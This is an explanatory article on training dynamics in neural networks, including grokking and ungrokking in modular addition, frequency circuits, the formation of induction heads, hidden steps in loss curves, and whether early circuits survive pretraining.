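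Measuring λ on different data can reveal differences between heads. Two induction heads had almost the same λ on general text, but one had a much higher λ on computer code. Ablation confirmed the difference, since removing that head did the most damage to patterns involving punctuation and symbols.

The method also led to evidence that an early circuit can change its role. The team suspected that the network might have to displace simple multigrams to learn complicated ones. To measure only the simple ones, they used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can't produce patterns that require two layers. From about stage 3, λ on this simple text fell relative to λ on real text in all the heads. Some of the largest falls were in a group of first-layer heads that mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.

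Ablation showed that one of these first-layer heads was responsible for one set of multigrams at step 8,500. By the end of training, at step 50,000, removing it mainly harmed bracket matching, which is also the speciality of a particular second-layer head. Wang and colleagues then disrupted only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head. Predictions for nested brackets got worse from about the time they expected the change of role, but by the end of training the disruption had little effect on simple brackets. They conclude that the first-layer heads forget some simple multigrams and begin to supply information to the second layer.

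They also give examples of multigrams that moved from the first layer to the second between those two checkpoints. The behaviour remained but a different component carried it out, as in the "moved" row of the two-unit example. λ alone could not have shown this, because a relative fall in λ is equally consistent with the pattern disappearing from the network. The examples come from a very small model, and in a larger one with spare heads, the simple multigrams might have stayed in the first layer.

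## Modular addition: circuits watched as they form and disappear

Vaintrob and Rimsky based their claims about timing on networks that learned modular addition. Each network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by a fixed prime $p$. For example, if $p = 7$, then 3 + 5 gives 1, as it would on a clock with seven hours. Researchers know what a finished circuit for this task looks like, so they can search earlier checkpoints for early signs of it.

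In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each training step was also one epoch, a full pass through the training pairs. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

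### Addition as rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at $ka/p$ of a full turn. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the position of their sum modulo $p$, because a full turn returns to the same point. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1.

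The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them by multiplication:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 3 + 5 this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°. A similar formula gives the sine. The output layer then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi k(a + b - c)/p)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. These are the scores for 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock:

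| Answer | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | **1** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum of all three | −0.50 | **3** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38 over the next-highest answers. Those next-highest answers differ between frequencies, so combining two frequencies widens the lead to 1.60, and combining all three widens it to 3.50. Each frequency is therefore a circuit that works alone and supplies part of the evidence for the right answer.

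With 113 numbers there are 56 different frequencies, because $k$ and $113 - k$ describe the same circle. At any single frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. Nanda and colleagues give the example of frequency 14, which gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8. Frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

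An idealised calculation shows how much each circuit contributes in a network that multiplies each frequency's scores by 10, adds them, and turns the totals into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. The order in which the frequencies arrive is invented. The last column shows how fast the loss falls, per unit of strength, when the next frequency starts to grow.

| Frequencies present | Probability of right answer | Loss | Pull on the next frequency |
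|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 4.73 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 7% | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| 14 and 35 | 37% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 14, 35 and 52 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first circuit leaves the pull on the second unchanged, and the pull all but vanishes once three are in place.

The trained transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sixth was present in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each input, but later layers made little use of it. Removing any of the five from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 units in the MLP layer, 433 each responded mainly to one frequency. Two of the four attention heads amplified all five frequencies, so the circuits were not fully separate. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies varied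 between runs.

### Memorisation, formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues followed the circuits through training by applying two measures to earlier checkpoints, both based on the five frequencies the final network uses. Restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the output, so it falls as the general circuits become accurate. Excluded loss removes them and uses the training pairs, so it measures how well the network could do by memorising alone.

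| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network's behaviour on the training pairs hardly changes, but the mechanism behind it does. Excluded loss rises because memorisation alone would now do worse on these pairs than before. The sum of squared weights falls throughout this phase, then more sharply during cleanup.

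The sudden rise in test accuracy comes during cleanup, after the general circuits have formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which reports the same three phases for related mathematical operations, attributes the delay to the memorising circuit, which adds wrong scores on pairs outside the training set. These can outweigh the scores from a general circuit that is already nearly right, so good test performance requires both a general solution and the absence of memorisation. The phases in that work partly overlapped, so the boundaries are approximate. In the four extra runs by Nanda and colleagues, memorisation again finished at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

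Both measures can miss circuits that form and later disappear. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If a useful circuit using some other frequency had formed at epoch 3,000 and disappeared by epoch 8,000, excluded loss would have counted its contribution as memorisation. So although the measurements are good evidence of how the surviving circuits grew, they are weak evidence that there were no others.

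The modular addition results show that the first thing the network learned, a set of memorised answers, did not last. This fits poorly with Vaintrob and Rimsky's claim that early circuits mostly survive, although they made that claim about large circuits. They expected losses mainly when a network runs short of weights, but this network had plenty and training still removed its memorised answers.

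### Why the memorising circuits disappear

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the removal by differences in efficiency between kinds of circuit. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers from small weights. Even after a network gets every training pair right, higher scores still reduce the loss by making its answers more confident. Weight decay, which they treat as a penalty on the sum of squared weights, limits the scores by favoring smaller weights.

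As an invented example, suppose each circuit has two equal weights, $u$ and $v$, and adds $g\,uv$ to the score of the right answer. Its penalty is $\tfrac12(u^2 + v^2)$, which equals the score it adds divided by $g$. Suppose also that $g$ is 1 for the memorising circuit and 4 for the general one, and that the network needs a total score of 10. The total penalty is 10 if the memorising circuit supplies the whole score, 6.25 if each circuit supplies half, and 2.5 if the general circuit supplies it all. Each unit of score that moves from the memorising circuit to the general one lowers the penalty by 0.75, while the fit to the training data stays the same.

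Training can therefore replace one circuit with the other without crossing a ridge. Without weight decay, the valley floor is level, because any mixture of the two circuits that totals 10 fits equally well. Weight decay makes the floor slope towards the general circuit. This explains, for one task, how a greedy process can lose a working circuit, a question Vaintrob and Rimsky left open.

In this example the memorising circuit vanishes completely. Varma and colleagues prove that in their simplified model a less efficient circuit may vanish or remain in weakened form, depending on how fast scores grow with the size of the weights. They also simulated two circuits to see what delays the fall in test loss. When the general circuit was efficient but slow to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When both circuits were learned equally fast, it fell immediately. When the general circuit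 was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

Their paper leaves open why general circuits are slower to learn. In the conversation with Hänni, Vaintrob suggests that it is because very little has to be right for each memorising circuit to work. A general circuit has more parts that must fit together, and a half-formed one grows faster than one that has barely started to form.

### Ungrokking

Each extra example gives a memorising circuit something new to store, so it needs larger weights to produce the same scores. A general circuit already handles the new example, so its weights don't need to grow. The theory therefore predicts that below some critical number of examples, memorising requires smaller weights than the general circuit does.

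Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm needed for memorisation and for general circuits separately. They obtained pure memorisation by training networks on random labels, and nearly pure general circuits by training on large datasets. The norm needed for memorisation rose with the number of examples, while the norm needed for general circuits did not, although both varied considerably between random starts.

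They then took networks that had learned the whole addition table, with 100% test accuracy, and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. Weight decay affects both circuits, so its strength does not change which is more efficient. Tests on other tasks gave similar results.

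During ungrokking, the general circuits still give the right answer for every remaining training pair, and the network has seen all those pairs before. The network stops generalizing only because a short list of answers has become more efficient to store than a rule. An established circuit can therefore disappear even when the network has enough weights and no new task to learn. Test accuracy measures only behaviour, though, so its collapse does not show how much of the old circuit remains in the weights.

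Close to the critical size, both kinds of circuit can contribute to the network's output. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, one at 83%, long after they had fitted the training data. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully, some with several plateaus. The researchers speculate that each rise came from a general circuit more efficient than the previous ones but slower to learn. If so, general circuits can also replace one another, but they did not trace individual circuits through these plateaus.

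### The cost of removing a shallow circuit

Quintin Pope had earlier proposed a different reason for general circuits to prevail. In his account, SGD strengthens a circuit whenever it helps with the current example. If a circuit memorises one answer, only one example strengthens it, and training on all the others gradually damages it. SGD strengthens circuits that cover many examples more often. Pope expected shallow circuits to merge into slightly more general ones, which would keep merging until one circuit handled the whole task.

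A commenter objected that a shallow circuit still produces correct answers, so removing it should raise the loss. The commenter compared the network to a metal made of many small crystals. A single crystal would have less energy, but the small ones never merge because the atoms would first have to cross an energy barrier. Another commenter replied that a network could hold both algorithms, add their outputs, and slowly turn one down while turning the other up. The first commenter answered that this only describes pruning a network that already has both algorithms, and does not explain how it acquired the second.

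Measurements by Nanda and colleagues largely settle this for modular addition. The network acquires both the memorised answers and the general circuits, because the circuits grow while the memorised answers still work. The barrier would matter more in a network too small to hold both at once.

Pope's mechanism works less well as a full explanation. Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every step, so their network never trained on the other examples alone, but it still generalised. In ungrokking, the general circuit still helps with every remaining example, so it should keep more support than memorisation, yet it loses to memorisation. The size of the weights each circuit needs explains both results better.

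Explicit weight decay can't fully explain grokking either. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained generalised only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself also tends towards small weights. Vaintrob says that the efficiently designed networks he trained with Rimsky often generalised immediately without regularisation, and that regularisation made some designs worse.

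In most of their designs, rapid generalisation began before the network had fitted half of the training pairs. Vaintrob calls this grokking too, although the usual definition requires the network to fit the training data first. A network that generalises this early has much less memorisation to remove. He also found that low learning rates made networks more likely to stay with a memorised solution, but he doesn't know whether they were stuck or just extremely slow. If they were stuck, some memorising valleys have no downhill path out, even when a more efficient circuit is available.

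### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked why a network keeps only a few of dozens of possible frequencies. They used a small MLP instead of a transformer and measured how much of each frequency its embedding contained, which they call the frequency's signal. At the start, the random embedding contained a little of every frequency. After training, three to five frequencies had strong signals and the rest had faded almost to zero.

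Over 10 starting embeddings, each with 50 training runs, the correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. When the team made a frequency's initial signal much stronger than the rest, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did, so the starting weights help cause which frequencies survive. Early growth also mattered. A simple classifier that used only the signal and its rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from the others with 83.8% accuracy.

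A head start did not always ensure that a frequency survived. When the researchers left only two frequencies with any appreciable signal, the stronger always survived, but the network sometimes replaced the weaker with one that had been almost absent.

Frequencies also help one another. When Ding and colleagues isolated a single circle, the network could not do the task. With two circles its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero, much as in the idealised calculation above. They could describe the growth and decay of the signals with simple linear equations, in which some pairs of frequencies supported each other and others competed. The idealised calculation suggests one reason why pairs differ. Once frequency 14 is in place, the pull on 35 is still 1.00, but the pull on 28 falls to 0.19, because 28 is double 14 and so gives high scores to many of the same wrong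 answers.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery within each unit, which starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The winning frequency tends to be one that starts strong and whose waves are already nearly in step. When the initial weights are small, the units hardly affect each other at first, so the frequencies in each unit compete separately. A small lead grows into a large one, as in the race between quadratic units.

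*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a unit trained on its own can end up with a mixture of frequencies instead of just one. An earlier theorem shows that units each learn a single frequency, but it assumes at least $4(p - 1)$ units, or 448 for $p = 113$. Training therefore does not guarantee the clean division into one circuit per frequency that researchers find in particular networks.

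### Pairs, triples and spare room

These results help explain the pairs and triples of circuits that Vaintrob and Rimsky saw, which would be unlikely under a purely greedy search. If every frequency is present from the start and grows from there, its finishing time depends largely on the strength of its initial signal. The first to finish barely slows the growth of most of the others, so two frequencies with similar initial signals will finish close together. Nobody has tested this explanation on the timing data from Vaintrob and Rimsky's runs, but researchers could check its prediction that the members of a pair began with similar signals.

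Vaintrob shared with Hänni a plot of the loss for each frequency during one run. Five frequencies became steadily more important and the others settled at an irrelevant level, which fits the claim that large circuits mostly last.

The embedding in that run had room for up to 12 circles, at two dimensions each. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 128 dimensions, enough for all 56 frequencies, but used only five, so lack of room does not explain why the others disappeared. Room has some effect, since Ding and colleagues found that larger embeddings kept more circles. But a few good circuits leave almost no loss for another to remove, and weight decay shrinks whatever is not helping. Most of the frequencies that vanish were only faint traces in the random starting weights, never working circuits, so their disappearance is not overwriting in the sense of the 2023 account.

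### The dispute over visible basins

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons about loss landscapes from these measurements. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* holds that the memorising algorithm and the general one both grow from the start of training. It suggests imagining two separate basins added together, with gradient descent going down both at once, so that an observer who looks only at the loss sees mainly the one that currently matters more. The post argues against a common picture of grokking, in which a network first settles into a basin for memorisation and then wanders along its bottom until it finds a way into the basin for the general algorithm.

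The commenter who defines basins strictly, as regions where the network runs exactly the same algorithm, replied that the measurements are not evidence against basins. By this definition, every newly memorised pair and every new piece of general circuitry changes the algorithm, so the network passes through dozens of basins or more between fitting the training data and grokking. When another reader asked whether the smooth curve of excluded loss contradicts this, the commenter said it does not, because the network is adding or removing small pieces everywhere along the curve.

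That part of the disagreement arises from the two meanings of "basin", and no measurement of the network could settle it. Both sides agree that there are three phases and that the change between them is gradual.

When the general algorithm begins depends on what counts as a beginning. Nanda and colleagues report that the network does not use the final frequencies during memorisation, so there is no sign of a working general circuit for the first 1,400 epochs. The post overstates the case if its claim is that such a circuit contributes to the output from the first step. But Ding and colleagues found that changing a frequency's initial signal changed its chance of survival, which supports the claim that the starting weights already contain the beginnings of the later circuits and that these affect what follows.

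In this task, the "search" inside the first valley is mostly a slow descent towards circuits that the network already contains in weak form. Restricted loss fell and the weights shrank steadily over thousands of epochs, which a random walk along a level floor would not explain.

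## The order in which language models learn circuits

The circuits for modular addition all do the same kind of work, and most can form without the others. Predicting text, by contrast, takes many different skills, some of which depend on others. The best-studied example of this dependence is a pair of attention heads that together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

### How an induction head works

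An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token. It then copies information from the positions that match best. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. Two heads in different layers can predict "Dursley" in three steps:

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and stores a record that the token before this one was "Mrs".
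2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer uses "Mrs" as its query. Its keys contain the stored records, so the position of "Dursley" matches.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises that word's probability.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones the model has never seen together.

Continuing a repeated sequence takes both a previous-token head and an induction head. The previous-token head records which token came before each position, and the induction head uses that record to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. But a previous-token head can also help with other predictions, such as common three-token phrases, so it may start to form first, as it did in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied.

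### When the heads form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve further into a text, by comparing the loss on the 50th token with the loss on the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump. Neither the heads nor the bump appeared in one-layer models, where no head can use another's output.

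The new circuit made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The loss on "Potter" rose during the window because the model now predicted "Dursley" there.

Matching times don't prove that the heads caused the improvement. Barez and colleagues add that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that its formation created the ability. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head's key at position $j$ became a mixture of two keys:

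$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; m\,k_j + (1 - m)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the mixing weight $m$, which lies between 0 and 1. The mixture replaces the previous-token head, so an induction circuit needs only one layer. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. The lack of information about previous tokens had therefore been preventing or delaying the circuit's formation.

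The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers had only 15 checkpoints for them. They also could not rule out that some broader change, such as learning to combine heads across layers, produced both the induction heads and the rest of the improvement.

Later work has narrowed some of these claims. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite evidence that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, handles tasks that a prompt demonstrates with a few examples. They also found that the window depends on how researchers set up training. If each update uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction heads start to form after about this many training tokens:

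$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, it gives about 820 million tokens but only 390 updates. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed times in models of 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

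Induction heads also form only if the training data make them useful. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text in which they controlled how often tokens repeated and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens repeated. When 10% of tokens were repeats, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time.

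Induction heads formed after fewer updates in these experiments when contexts were longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the opposite in a simplified transformer, where the time to form an induction head grew with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another study: a longer stretch of natural text contains more repeated pairs and gives each update more tokens, which can outweigh the difficulty of searching a longer context. Muşat and colleagues also proved that training in their model stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the new head.

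### Parts that form together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested whether the previous-token head forms completely before the induction head in two-layer transformers. Each input contained two images with random labels, then a third image of the same kind as one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. Accuracy levelled off at 50%, as the network guessed between the two labels, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

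The researchers used a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they fixed some activations at the values a working circuit would produce and let the network learn everything else. When they supplied perfect attention to the previous token, the plateau and the jump remained much as before. When they supplied the whole output of the previous-token head, the jump still occurred but was sharper, lasting about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The plateau disappeared only when they also supplied other parts. They conclude that three parts interact: storing the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the answer.

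A reduced version of their toy model shows why. Its output is the product $abc$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1 - abc)^2$. Each number that the model has to learn starts at 0.1. Gradient flow takes 9.1 units of time to bring the product to one half. If $c$ is fixed at 1, it takes 2.3 units, and learning still starts slowly and then jumps. If $b$ and $c$ are both fixed at 1, it takes 0.6 units, and the loss falls fastest at the start.

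Each of the three numbers can start growing before the others have finished, because it gets a gradient as long as the others are even slightly different from zero. Two parts can therefore form at the same time even if each is useless without the other.

The order in which heads form can also depend on which other heads are present. All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' network developed some induction behaviour. Each could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. Extra heads similarly shorten the plateaus in linear self-attention. One head was the second to form in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone.

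### A simple solution that causes a delay

Early circuits can also slow the learning of later ones. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, random sequences where each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Every training sequence came from a new chain with its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

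The sequence A B C A B C A B C A illustrates the available strategies for predicting the next symbol. A uniform guess gives each symbol a 33% chance. Counting single symbols favours A, which fills 4 of the 10 places. Counting pairs favours B, which has followed A all three times. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one imaginary count for each symbol, which gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 67%.

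The transformers learned to count single symbols first, then pairs. The loss dropped quickly to the level of single-symbol counting, stayed nearly flat for a long time, and then dropped close to the best possible value as a circuit for counting pairs formed. When each symbol depended on the two before it, the networks started with uniform guesses, then used counts of single symbols, then pairs, and finally triples.

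Edelman and colleagues then changed the training data so that single-symbol counts carried no information. Networks trained on this data learned to count pairs much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of data. In the staircase functions that Abbe and colleagues studied, an easy early gain helps the network learn the next part, but here the early gain from counting single symbols delays learning to count pairs.

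Edelman and colleagues explain the delay with a minimal model with two sets of weights, $v$ and $W$. The weights $v$ control how far back the first layer attends, and $W$ controls which symbols the second layer treats as a match.

| Strategy | First layer, $v$ | Second layer, $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Count single symbols | Looks at the current position | Treats all symbols as matches |
| Count pairs | Looks one position back | Matches only identical symbols |

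At the start, $W$ treats all symbols alike, and the gradient on $v$ mostly favours the current position. The gradient begins to favour the previous position only after $W$ has started to match identical symbols. The second layer therefore learns its part before the first, the reverse of the order in which information flows through them. The evidence for this order is less clear in full transformers. The minimal model also spends little or no time counting single symbols.

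The two rows of the table also require different values for both sets of weights. In this model, the better solution lies outside the valley of the simpler one. Training replaces the simpler solution and does not preserve its relationship, even though the new solution is more complex.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that these networks never run out of new data. This removes the competition with memorised answers that shaped the results in modular addition.

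### How a smooth curve can hide steps

Induction heads are unusual in leaving a visible mark on the loss curve, which is smooth for most of a language model's training. But many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a model has to learn 20 skills, each responsible for 0.1 of the loss, and skill $i$ is half learned at time $i$. The loss that remains from it at time $t$ is

$$\frac{0.1}{1 + e^{(t - i)/0.3}}$$

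This is an S-curve that takes 1.3 units of time to fall from 90% to 10% of its starting height.

| Time | Loss from skill 10 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.100 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.097 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.000 | 0.85 |

Nearly all of skill 10's improvement comes between times 9 and 11, while the total loss falls by 0.10 in every interval. The slope of the total loss stays within about 6% of its average over this period. A skill responsible for ten times as much of the loss would produce a visible drop, which may explain why induction heads produce one. However, a smooth curve isn't evidence of hidden steps, because skills that improve gradually would also produce one.

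In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea to explain why loss falls as a power law when models and datasets grow. They propose that networks learn discrete units of knowledge and skill, called quanta, starting with those used most often in the data. If the frequency of use follows a power law, so does the loss. Suppose, for example, that the $k$-th quantum contributes $1/k^2$ to the loss until the model learns it. The remaining loss is about 0.095 after 10 quanta and about 0.010 after 100, so learning ten times as many divides the loss by nearly ten. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to group its predictions into skills, and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law.

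This fit is weak evidence that the quanta form one at a time, because common skills would also finish first if all skills grew from the start at speeds that depended on their frequency. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for such subtasks and suggests that networks learn them gradually in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model in which skills form one after another. This model fits published results on model size and training time somewhat better than the quantization model does, but the paper does not present it as a full account of scaling.

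### Splitting the loss

One way to look for hidden steps is to split the loss into parts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, did this by example and by direction in weight space. Splitting by example separates skills that different examples need, but one example may need several skills. For each example, they therefore estimated how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction $b$:

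$$\Delta L_b \approx g_b\,\Delta_b + \tfrac12\,\lambda_b\,\Delta_b^2$$

Here $\Delta_b$ is how far the weights moved along $b$, and $g_b$ and $\lambda_b$ are the slope and curvature of the example's loss in that direction. They took the directions from the steepest Hessian eigenvectors at successive checkpoints and discarded those along which the average loss rose over training, because the weights often bounce back and forth along the steepest directions without making progress. Then they grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

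The method, which splits the loss by direction in weight space, was first tested on a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the skill of carrying a 1 from one column to the next. In the group with the most carrying, only 51% of the examples involved it, compared with 97% when the loss was split by direction. About 36% of the groups from the split loss improved suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, whereas none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did.

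In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, many groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Sometimes a movement that helped one group hurt another. For example, movement along one direction improved predictions of noun phrases that rename the noun before them but worsened predictions of similar phrases, such as items in a list. The gains were generally larger than the losses.

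These results support the idea that a smooth average hides sudden changes. But a direction in weight space isn't necessarily a circuit, and we can't tell from the timing of an improvement when its circuit began to form. The method also requires a lot of resources for larger models, because it uses Hessian eigenvectors and frequent checkpoints.

### Telling sequence from parallel growth

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a similar order across language models, with simpler skills appearing before the tasks that combine them. Predictions based on the models' internal representations explained, on average, 68 to 84% of the variation in how performance on unseen combined tasks developed.

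Models could learn circuits in the same order even if the circuits grow in parallel, because models trained on similar text see the same patterns most often. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found that models learned certain linguistic behaviours in distinct stages. An earlier study, which used a less direct measure, found a similar order but gradual, parallel learning. The newer paper accepts that differences in frequency could explain the order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other explanations from the literature, including prerequisites and imbalances between tasks.

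Experiments that change the earlier circuit are more informative than the order alone. They separate three cases:

| Test | Independent circuits | Earlier circuit is a prerequisite | Earlier circuit is a distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the earlier circuit from the start | No change in the later one | Later one forms sooner | Later one forms later |
| Prevent the earlier circuit | No change in the later one | Later one forms late or never | Later one forms sooner |
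| Track the later circuit's growth rate as the earlier one forms | Stays steady | Rises | Falls |

By these tests, previous-token information is a prerequisite for induction, and single-symbol counting is a distraction from counting pairs. Measuring the growth rate is useful because an independent circuit can look dormant while it is still growing, as the weak mode does in the two-mode linear network.

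One skill can also depend on another because of how a network learns, even when the task doesn't require it. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on addition failed to learn any of the lower digits when the thousands digit was replaced with a random one, although nobody needs the thousands digit to work out the units. The random digit may also have made every update noisier, so this is less direct evidence of dependence than supplying a missing part. The paper also reports that skills learned in parallel can interfere with each other, sometimes permanently.

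### Teaching a sub-circuit first

A curriculum trains a network on easier data before harder data, and is a practical way to supply an earlier circuit. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Easing Optimization Paths*, used a curriculum to train a small one-layer transformer. The network had to add only the first five numbers in a list and give the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. With $p = 2$, the inputs were zeros and ones. The attention layer learned to group the lists by this sum, from 0 to 5, and the next layer learned to turn each sum into a remainder.

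A network trained from scratch on 2,048 examples with $p = 4$ memorised them and failed on new lists. Another network, trained on the $p = 2$ task for 3,000 epochs and then on the $p = 4$ task for 7,000, generalised. In a version small enough to plot, the six groups of totals became 16, one for each total from 0 to 15. The later circuit seems to have extended the earlier one instead of leaving it unchanged.

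A useful sub-circuit can exist even if training on the full task never finds it. Odonnat and colleagues found a high ridge in the loss on the straight line between the memorising network and the generalising one, and they argue that this ridge is why the memorising network got stuck. The ridge is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curved path might go around it. Even two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can have a ridge on the straight line between them.

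Early training can help a model learn a later task that it does not closely resemble. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that language models trained briefly on formal derivations before ordinary text outperformed models trained without the derivations within the first billion tokens of text, and kept their lead for more than 100 billion. Their final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 11.07, compared with 11.18 without the derivations, and they learned elementary skills faster and better. The models may have reused circuits learned from the derivations, but the lasting lead could also have come from starting weights better suited to further training.

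## Whether early circuits last through pretraining

A network can learn circuits in a clear order and later lose the first ones. Vaintrob and Rimsky expected most early circuits to last unless the network ran short of weights. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, is a hard test of this because it continues long after the first circuits form. In one widely studied family of models, induction heads appear within the first 1% of training.

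Most of the evidence concerns whether the behaviour remains and whether the same components produce it. Few experiments come close to testing the third sense of survival, whether the same relationship among the weights still holds.

### One algorithm, changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints for each size. The researchers chose four tasks that even small models can learn. In one, the model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John".

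Once a model began to learn a task, its performance nearly always rose or held steady, apart from small dips. The only marked decline was in the smallest model, which got worse at matching verbs to their subjects towards the end of training.

Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head raised the probability of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It stopped doing this late in training, just when a head six layers later started.

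To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model handles the sentence about John and Mary:

1. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

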